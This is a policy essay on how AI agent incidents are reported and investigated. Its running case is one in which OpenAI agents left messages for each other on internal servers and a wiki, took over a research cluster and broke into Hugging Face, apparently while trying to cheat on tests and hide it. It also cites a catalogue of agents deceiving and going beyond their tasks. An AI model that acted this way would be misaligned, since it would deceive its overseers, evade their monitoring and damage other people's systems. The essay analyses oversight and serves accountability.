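California's SB 53, which also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, makes the largest developers set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, though it need not share a report with a director accused in it. Such a channel might have let the two employees' warning bypass the executives who set the timetable.

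SB 53 also bans contracts that stop these staff from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and it bans retaliation for such reports. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. It doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue. A company could probably work out who had used its anonymous channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

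SB 53 also defines danger narrowly. Staff who report a danger that breaks no law are protected only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in a single incident. An employee who thinks that many small incidents are adding up to something serious may not qualify. An employee who reported the German wiki would not qualify either, unless they reasonably believed that the posts, or OpenAI's handling of them, had broken a law. The law therefore gives the least protection to the early warnings that a confidential channel is best at collecting.

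The EU's AI Office opened its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which people can answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous, which removes the main drawback of anonymity. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026. This was about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

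The AI Office also enforces the Act, so its tool is closer to a complaints line than to NASA's system. Someone who only suspects that two harmless events are connected may hesitate to tell a regulator that can fine their employer.

**Federal proposals.** Congress was still considering protections for AI whistleblowers in August 2026. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for them in 2024 because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A federal law could also cover staff outside California.

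The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement lets member companies use what they learn from each other only for safety and security, such as improving monitoring or planning for incidents. It covers "capabilities of concern", which include model autonomy, so OpenAI could probably have told the other members about its agents' message boards. The agreement's category for threats would not have fitted, because it covers people who attack models, not models that attack other people's systems.

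There is no public sign that OpenAI did so. In a November 2025 review of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute said the details of how members carry out and use the agreement were unclear. It also found no visible evidence of systematic sharing by xAI, which is not a member. The Irregular incidents would have been a good test of the agreement, since OpenAI, Anthropic and apparently Meta all belong to the Forum and all had models that reached real systems during tests. But Anthropic began searching its logs two days after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that the announcement, rather than private sharing, prompted the search.

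Private reports to METR are better documented. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the incidents METR studied came from public documents, its own tests and private reports from companies. The resulting catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases, of which 25 involved both deception and an agent knowingly going beyond its task.

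This channel comes closer to the aviation system than anything else in AI, because it collects private reports and publishes an analysis of the patterns in them. But the companies decide what to report, and no employee can use it without their employer's permission.

### Can AI copy the aviation system?

NASA can keep a pilot who files a report anonymous because thousands of others file them too. In February 2026 alone, it received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots. A report about agents using an internal package server as a message board could have come from only a handful of companies, and OpenAI would have recognised it immediately. If five people had seen the board, each would have come under suspicion, even if the report named no one.

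One reply is that protecting the person matters more than protecting the company. The body that receives a report could show the reporter the edited version and let them decide whether to risk sending it on. It could also ask every developer the same question, such as whether agents had used shared servers to exchange messages. The developer concerned would then have to search its logs without learning that anybody had reported it, and the others might find something too. Asking every developer would take longer than a direct warning, so it suits near misses better than attacks in progress.

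Confidentiality can also help a company avoid publicity. For example, the European Commission would not reveal when it received OpenAI's report about the wiki. A developer could similarly tell METR or the Forum about an embarrassing event in confidence and then claim to have handled it responsibly.

Aviation limits what confidentiality covers. A report to NASA doesn't cancel any other duty, and accidents are not protected. NASA has also stated that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. A reporting system for AI incidents could follow this by protecting employees who report but giving companies no exemption from penalties or publication.

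Secrecy agreements are a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down. SB 53 would now override some of these agreements, but only for reports to certain recipients. A federal agency that ran a confidential reporting system would probably count as a "federal authority", but METR would not, because it is a private organisation.

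OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why confidential reporting matters. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed them two days after its president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside evaluators. One of the three had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers deny going beyond their jobs, and one says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

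The article is not a neutral account, because Koch helps AI whistleblowers and wrote it with two other critics of OpenAI. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but other staff will have drawn their own conclusions about talking to evaluators. Those staff need to trust a confidential channel too, not only the people who would report anyway.

Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI staff have almost no unions. There are so few leading developers that a voluntary system that needed their consent, as the railway system did, could fail if two or three refused. It would be safer to let staff report whether or not their employer takes part.

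Aviation's incentive for reporting doesn't transfer well either. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep their licence, but AI researchers don't have licences. They would also usually be reporting an AI agent's mistake rather than their own, and perhaps how managers responded. Such a report is less embarrassing for the researcher but more threatening to the employer, so researchers would need protection from dismissal rather than from fines.

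NASA's aviation safety reporting system passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the reporter's name included. Copying this exception for AI incidents could remove protection from people who report the most serious ones, because somebody may argue that an AI agent breaking into another company's server is a crime. A reporting system for AI incidents should withhold the reporter's name unless the reporter may have deliberately broken the law.

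AI also has no obvious equivalent of NASA. Wei and Heim mention bills that would have created or explored voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate AI companies. But the institute is part of the Commerce Department, which would receive the mandatory reports under both House bills on AI incidents. The institute could still run a confidential reporting system if the law barred it from sharing names with the rest of the department, though AI companies' staff might trust it less than pilots trust NASA.

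Reports about AI incidents have one advantage over aviation reports, which NASA rarely checks. A developer's transcripts often survive for months, so an investigator can check a report against them if it gives a date and the name of a server. This also makes it easier to dismiss a false or malicious report.

### When a confidential report should lead further

The Frontier Model Forum fears that companies will share less if sharing can create a duty to report. The best answer is to base the duty on what happened, so that sharing an event in confidence neither makes it reportable nor excuses a company from reporting it.

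The following rule applies that principle to reports by staff. "The receiving body" is whichever organisation runs the confidential system.

1. If an event appears to meet a legal reporting trigger, the receiving body tells the authority and the developer within two working days, without naming the reporter. The developer must then file its own report. If it already knew about the event, its deadline runs from when it first knew.
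2. If the event meets no trigger, the receiving body compares it with other reports from the previous six months. If the same control has failed twice, or agents have done much the same forbidden thing twice, it tells the authority and the developer within two working days, again without naming anyone.
3. If an investigation is open, the receiving body tells the investigators about any event that involved the same model, system or behaviour, or about relevant records that the developer has not given them.
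4. The investigators check the report against the logs. Within ten working days they either ask for wider terms of reference or record how else somebody will deal with the event, and why.
5. An unsupported report from one person is enough to start a check. Widening an investigation requires a supporting record or a second, independent witness.

A developer may dislike the third clause, because inviting investigators would also let its staff expand the investigation. METR's team already worried that a harsh report would discourage such invitations. The fifth clause limits the burden, since one disgruntled employee could prompt a search of the logs but could not redirect the whole investigation.

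The rule would have had mixed results at OpenAI. A report in late May about the first message board would have led to no further action, because nobody had yet reported a similar event. Suppose a responder had then reported the second board on Monday 29 June. At NASA's pace of five working days, allowing for the Independence Day holiday, analysts would have finished screening the report by 7 July, the day cyber evaluations resumed. The notice would have taken two more working days, reaching OpenAI's leaders and the authority by 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

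That assumes somebody would have filed a report. The on-call staff had advised that the run could continue, so they may have seen nothing worth reporting. A confidential channel can help people who are worried, but staff also need training to recognise which events are serious enough to report.

The wiki is a better case for the rule because some people at OpenAI knew about it and, according to Reuters, felt pressure to keep quiet. If one of them had filed a report on 3 August and the receiving body had passed it on that day, the METR and Redwood team would have had until 17 August to respond, four days before it submitted its last draft. The team might well have decided that the wiki needed a separate investigation, but it could still have listed the posts among the events it left out. The public would then have learned of them on 26 August, five days before OpenAI replied to Congress without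 mentioning them.

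## Who should have the power to set the scope

If someone at OpenAI had told the METR and Redwood team about the German wiki in early August, the team could have asked to look into it, but OpenAI could have refused because the investigators were working under an agreement with the company that they could not change on their own. A prosecutor could have started with the wiki without asking permission, but only if the posts might have broken a law.

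The table compares the four kinds of body that might hold this power.

| Who sets the scope | Who can widen it | Power to compel evidence | Who decides what to publish | Exposure to lawsuits and budget cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its managers | Over its own staff and systems only | Its managers | Others can sue over what its report reveals; managers can cut the investigation's budget |
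| An outside evaluator under contract | The evaluator and the company together | None | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions or veto | The company can sue for breach of contract; donors and developers can withdraw support |
| A regulator or prosecutor | The office itself, within the laws it enforces | Subpoenas or similar orders | The office, though often only once it brings a case | Companies can challenge its demands in court; legislators set its budget |
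| A standing public investigator | The investigator, within its statute | Subpoenas, if the statute grants them | The investigator, which may have a duty to publish | Legislators can cut its budget; a president may try to replace its members |

### The company and the outside evaluator

A company can widen its own investigation quickly because it has the logs, the people who understand them and the computing power to search them. OpenAI's look-back review has covered far more than any outsider's work. But the managers who set the scope may also have made the decisions under investigation, and OpenAI's vague footnote to Congress suggests that they may choose to publish very little.

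An outside evaluator has some leverage because it can refuse terms it considers too narrow and publicly explain why. This is easier if it doesn't need the developer's money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for investigating AI incidents. However, independent funding doesn't give an evaluator access to a developer's logs.

Donors can also cause distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has supported a lot of AI safety research. This criticism is weak evidence against a particular finding, but it matters if an investigation is meant to settle a public argument.

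The METR and Redwood investigation didn't settle who should have the power to set an investigation's scope. When Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation in September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outside team's work as "incomplete and limited in scope".

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for a standing investigator. It is an independent federal agency with about 400 staff. The president nominates its five board members, and the Senate confirms them.

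Federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate civil aircraft accidents in the United States, as well as serious railway, pipeline and marine accidents, whether or not anyone asks it to. The board can also investigate other transport accidents if it considers them catastrophic or if they involve "problems of a recurring character". That phrase would be very useful in a law on AI incidents, because it lets an investigator act on a pattern even when the latest event is fairly small. The board can also carry out special investigations, as it did at Norfolk Southern.

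A major aviation investigation usually goes as follows:

1. The board sends a team to the site under an investigator-in-charge. Operators have to preserve the wreckage and records.
2. The investigator-in-charge invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to become parties. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and a union. The Federal Aviation Administration always takes part.
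3. Specialists from the board lead small groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance, and the parties supply engineers to work in them.
4. The board normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month. It can issue urgent safety recommendations at any time.
5. The board's staff analyse the evidence without the parties, who may send in their own proposed findings.
6. The board members vote on the probable cause and publish a final report, typically one to two years after the accident.

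The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. It cannot fine anyone or order a repair. Its recommendations are not binding, although the Department of Transportation has to respond to those addressed to the department.

The party system gives the board access to expertise it could not afford to keep on staff. The company that built an aircraft's door mechanism understands it better than anyone else. Parties have to send technical people, and the rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants.

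The system's weakness is that the manufacturer helps establish facts that could cost it billions. After reviewing the system at the board's request, the RAND Corporation recommended in 2000 that the board draw more on independent experts. The problem hasn't gone away. In 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing gave journalists unpublished information from the investigation, along with its own view of the causes. The board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information but kept it as a party, presumably because it still needed Boeing's help.

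The board also keeps its work apart from questions of blame. Its regulations describe an investigation as fact-finding with no opposing sides, and federal law bars people suing for damages from using the board's report, including its conclusions, as evidence. They can still use the factual reports that investigators write during the investigation, for example to show a jury which bolts were missing.

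If this system had applied to OpenAI in July, the investigator rather than the company would have chosen the dates, and OpenAI's engineers would have explained the logs and helped to reconstruct the message board. Hugging Face could have joined as a second party, which would have let the team compare Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's transcripts. The team would still have depended on OpenAI's engineers to understand OpenAI's systems, and it would have needed a test of completeness like the one METR used just as much.

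### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its part-time members were senior federal officials and security experts from private companies.

No law required the board to investigate anything. The Secretary of Homeland Security decided when to convene it, and the board and the department could largely choose the subjects. Even the president's instruction had limited effect. His executive order directed the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had broken into several federal agencies. The board's first report was instead about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and it never produced a full review of SolarWinds.

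The board's freedom to choose what it investigated helped with its second report, which covered Lapsus$ and similar groups. Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers who had broken into a series of companies. The board could treat the intrusions as a single subject without first proving that the same people were responsible for all of them.

The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Microsoft cooperated with a review of an intrusion into its email service, and the board's 2024 report still concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. But Microsoft had strong reasons to take part because it sells a great deal to the federal government. A company with less government business might have declined, and the board could have done little about it.

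In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into US telephone companies that officials attributed to China. The review stopped because the board existed only under an executive order and a departmental memo.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

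Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed an NTSB-style body in a September 2026 Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they know, the only people who have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

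Their investigator would be a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony, and with staff able to examine the AI systems involved. It could bring in outside experts such as METR. According to LawAI, Arnold had called in August for mandatory reporting combined with the ability to investigate serious incidents. The two ideas fit together well because the investigator can learn about incidents from the reports and check whether the reports are complete.

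Arnold and Llerena also propose limits to protect developers. Investigations would open only on "clear triggers" and be "bound to the incident". The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority over the others.

The second of these limits needs more work. If "the incident" means the break-in at Hugging Face, the investigator would have roughly the scope OpenAI gave METR, but with better access. The May message board and the wiki would again be out of scope. Congress could keep the protection and avoid this problem by limiting the investigation to the incident and any event the investigator reasonably believes is linked to it. The investigator would publish the reason for each addition, and a developer could object without stopping the investigation.

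METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. He discussed both the attack and patterns across the industry, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter also called for more public disclosure about the most capable models and about incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

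Painter told senators at the hearing that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious goal, which was to cheat on the tests and hide it. An investigator who started from the damage at Hugging Face might never have discovered that goal, whereas METR did because its questions covered the agents' reasoning. A legal trigger based on damage can reasonably decide when an investigation opens, but it shouldn't also decide what the investigation covers.

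In November, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a review board covering cybersecurity and AI. The bill came amid repeated technology outages, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology companies and the federal cybersecurity agency.

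Whether such a board would help with linked AI incidents depends on what triggers a review, what powers the board has and whether it may review a series of incidents together. A trigger written for outages would miss much of what OpenAI's agents did, because the wiki posts and the May message board took nobody's service offline. Without subpoena power, the board would face the same risk of refusals as its predecessor. If each review had to concern a single significant incident, the board could not examine a series of attacks together, as its predecessor did with Lapsus$.

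Another bill, by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). This testing might reveal that a model tends to leave messages for other agents, but it would not reveal who at a company had noticed.

### Objections to a public investigator

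A public body with copies of a developer's transcripts and training data would be an attractive target for spies. Small organisations are vulnerable too. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole METR's key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

A public investigator could leave the data with the developer and read it there, as the METR and Redwood team did with OpenAI's transcripts, if it had the power to forbid deletions. Leaving the evidence with the developer also carries some risk, since OpenAI's agents took over one of its research clusters in July. Statutory protection of the kind Arnold and Llerena propose seems sufficient for trade secrets, and the NTSB has handled aircraft makers' designs for decades.

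Few people can make sense of thousands of transcripts from a new model, and developers pay most of them far more than a government could. A new agency would probably struggle to hire even twenty. It could borrow experts from METR and similar groups, include the developer's engineers as parties to the investigation, and use AI to read the transcripts. Borrowing experts would raise the dispute over evaluators' backers that Curi describes, so the agency should contract with several groups that don't share the same donors. Investigating only serious or recurring incidents would also help, because it would probably limit the agency to a handful of cases a year.

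**Speed.** An NTSB-style final report would take two years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. METR published its findings on Hugging Face four weeks after agreeing terms. But the NTSB publishes early facts within about a month and can recommend changes before the final report. Analyzing causes is the slow part of its work, and the METR investigation was quick partly because it left out causes in training and decisions by managers.

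**Political control** is the objection with the most evidence behind it. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in one day. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked staff at the federal AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

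An administration that wants AI companies to do well, or that has quarrelled with one of them, could use the choice of scope to help or punish a developer. It could avoid a damaging finding by excluding the relevant question from the investigation, so that it would have nothing to suppress later.

A statute reduces the risk of interference but doesn't remove it. Congress can require the investigator to open a case when a trigger is met. This removes the least visible form of interference, which is to stop a case from being opened. Congress can also require the investigator to publish its terms of reference and any instruction it receives from elsewhere in government. Fixed terms and seats for both political parties help if courts enforce them. Relying on a public investigator alone would still be unwise, so developers should continue to let in outside evaluators who can publish a different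 account.

A company may tell outsiders it has invited things that it would never tell the government. This concern deserves a careful answer because OpenAI already faces several official inquiries, which probably affect what it will say more than a new safety investigator would.

### The Senate subcommittee

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions and requested records of its policies and its handling of rogue agents, all due by 1 October. He said it was reckless to keep testing after staff had noticed problems.

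The METR and Redwood investigation stopped before reaching these questions. The Senate can investigate almost anything on which Congress might pass a law, including why the evaluation resumed on 7 July, and it doesn't need to suspect a crime.

According to TechSpot, Blumenthal's separate letter included questions about earlier containment failures, websites that agents had used to coordinate, and restrictions on the independent investigators. Of all the official requests for information, this one comes closest to covering the whole series, and it is the only one known to include questions about the terms under which outsiders had investigated. But a letter from a senator in the minority party does not oblige anyone to answer.

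The first hearing showed that a subcommittee learns little about an incident from witnesses who weren't involved in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The five witnesses came from METR, two other AI research organisations, a law school and an industrial security company, and none of them could explain what OpenAI's on-call staff had been thinking on 27 June.

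Senate committees can issue subpoenas, though enforcing one against an unwilling company can take months. Congress is also poorly equipped to read transcripts, and its hearings often turn to other subjects. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators spent part of the hearing arguing over whether a slowdown would help China.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Starks (2026), *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), so they will choose the committee chairs and take control of the inquiry from January 2027. House Democrats have already signalled that they will investigate AI companies and seek new rules (Johnson (2026), *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). In an August letter led by Rep. Casar's office, some of them asked OpenAI for its logs and called for a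 full investigation into its culpability. They could not compel OpenAI to comply then, but as committee chairs they could issue subpoenas.

This could produce the broadest inquiry so far. It also makes the scope depend on an election, and another election could narrow it again. In the Brennan Center brief *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urges the government to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind. A congressional committee is well suited to that job, provided someone else establishes the technical facts.

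### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

Nguyen and colleagues list the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the bodies looking into the incident. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that this ban could be one basis for holding an AI company to account.

The FTC could investigate whether OpenAI's public statements about safety were true. It might compare what OpenAI wrote about customer data in August with the leak of ChatGPT users' images. It can demand documents and testimony, but it would treat a message board on an internal server mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew. It normally keeps an investigation confidential until it brings a case or reaches a settlement, and if it drops the investigation, the public may learn nothing.

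The states are working from different descriptions of the same events. Alabama and Montana announced their investigations as responses to a data breach. An investigator who starts from a breach will ask whose data the agents took. That question leads to Hugging Face's servers and perhaps to the ChatGPT images, but away from the wiki. California's attorney general sued in November, and according to CalMatters the complaint attributes the attack to a lack of safeguards. Florida has asked a court for a temporary injunction. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a coalition of state attorneys general.

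A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also went to court, suing OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. According to Liu, the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group can demand documents relevant to its claim, and many of these could become public at trial, unlike a regulator's files.

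### The European Commission

The European Commission had received OpenAI's report about the wiki by early September, so it is one of the few authorities known to have been told directly. Since August it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and impose fines, including for incorrect answers to its requests.

The power to evaluate a model could be the most valuable of these. If the Commission could run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could attempt the experiments that METR had no chance to do. But OpenAI would have its best legal argument against giving access to that model, because of the AI Act's research exclusion. The Commission could get access to GPT-5.6 Sol more easily, but testing it would explain less of the attack, since few of the agents ran on it.

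The Commission also looks for breaches of the Act. It could find out when OpenAI learned of each incident in order to decide whether a report was late. It has no duty to publish a history of the whole series, and it would have to protect any trade secrets it found.

### Where the inquiries overlap, and what they leave out

| Inquiry | What it can examine | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee | Almost anything relevant to possible legislation, including managers' decisions | Little technical capacity; a change of chair in January |
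| FTC | Unfair practices and misleading statements | Normally confidential unless it leads to a case or settlement |
| State attorneys general | Breaches of state law, including on data, consumer protection and computer access | Each state's laws and its own description of the event |
| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act, including incident reporting | Disputed power over unreleased models |

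Investigators in every inquiry in the table will probably ask what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and why testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI may have to answer these questions four or more times, under different rules and to different deadlines, and its lawyers will want every answer to match. The overlap is wasteful, but it provides a check because officials can learn from any differences between the answers.

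Far fewer of the inquiries have a reason to study events that harmed nobody. The May message board broke no obvious law, and a prosecutor who finds it in the files will use it to show that OpenAI had a warning, without asking why agents started leaving notes for one another. Much the same is true of causes in training, which could matter a great deal for preventing the next incident but very little for deciding whether this one was illegal.

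Links between companies get even less attention. Investigators looking into OpenAI have no particular reason to ask Anthropic or Meta what their models did in Irregular's exercises. None of the inquiries is required to find out how many incidents there have been. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried at the hearing that policymakers don't know the number, because companies may never report many of them.

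None of them has to publish a full account, either. In early November, Nguyen and colleagues could still trace nearly everything known about the attack to four sources: OpenAI's August report, the August report by METR and Redwood, Hugging Face's timeline, and the Black Hat talk. Three of these came from the companies involved, and the METR and Redwood report existed because OpenAI had allowed it.

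A standing investigator could fill these gaps without replacing the other inquiries. The NTSB's statute gives its investigations priority over those of other federal agencies. The exception is when the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, in which case the FBI takes the lead. An AI investigator would need a similar rule, so that it gets to the evidence first and others can use the facts it establishes. Congress would have to define "intentional crime" carefully, because an AI agent may appear to break into a server on purpose even if nobody at the company intended it.

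### What a company tells a safety investigator when it may be sued

The topics that OpenAI excluded from the METR and Redwood investigation included the effectiveness of its safeguards. If Hugging Face or a state sues for negligence, that is one of the first things a court will examine. A careful lawyer would have recommended much the same exclusions, but no public evidence shows that lawyers chose them because of the risk of a lawsuit, and speed and trade secrets explain some of them.

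A confidentiality contract gives a company little protection in a lawsuit. If OpenAI tells METR something in confidence, a court can still order METR to hand over its notes. A company expecting lawsuits is therefore safest telling an outside evaluator nothing about its managers that the evaluator couldn't learn from the transcripts. This may also be why companies are more comfortable with voluntary investigations of a model's behaviour than of their management.

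What a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove also matters. Ohm told the hearing that hacking laws often depend on intent, a standard written for human offenders. Hawley plans a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design. Under either approach, the case depends on what people at the company knew, so the company has a strong reason to keep quiet about the warnings of May and June.

Ohm also wants strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. A company would then have to pay even if its staff hadn't been careless. This would remove much of the reason to hide what staff knew, since admitting to an ignored warning would no longer decide the case. An admission might still increase what the company owes if a court could add punitive damages. Strict liability wouldn't have helped with Hugging Face, where the agents caused none of these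 harms.

Congress could remedy this more directly by following the NTSB's rule on reports and barring plaintiffs from using an AI investigator's conclusions in court. It could extend the same protection to what individual employees tell the investigator. Logs, messages and transcripts should stay available to everyone. Otherwise a company could hand over its most damaging records to the safety investigator first and then claim that nobody else may use them.

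This would make some evidence harder to use, and a prosecutor might lose a confession, so critics of corporate secrecy may see it as favouring OpenAI. But OpenAI keeps unusually detailed records, so a prosecutor could usually use the messages to show that staff had seen an alert. The messages often won't show why staff thought it was safe to continue. The on-call staff who gave that advice on 27 June could explain their reasoning in an hour, but at the moment any lawyer would tell them not to.
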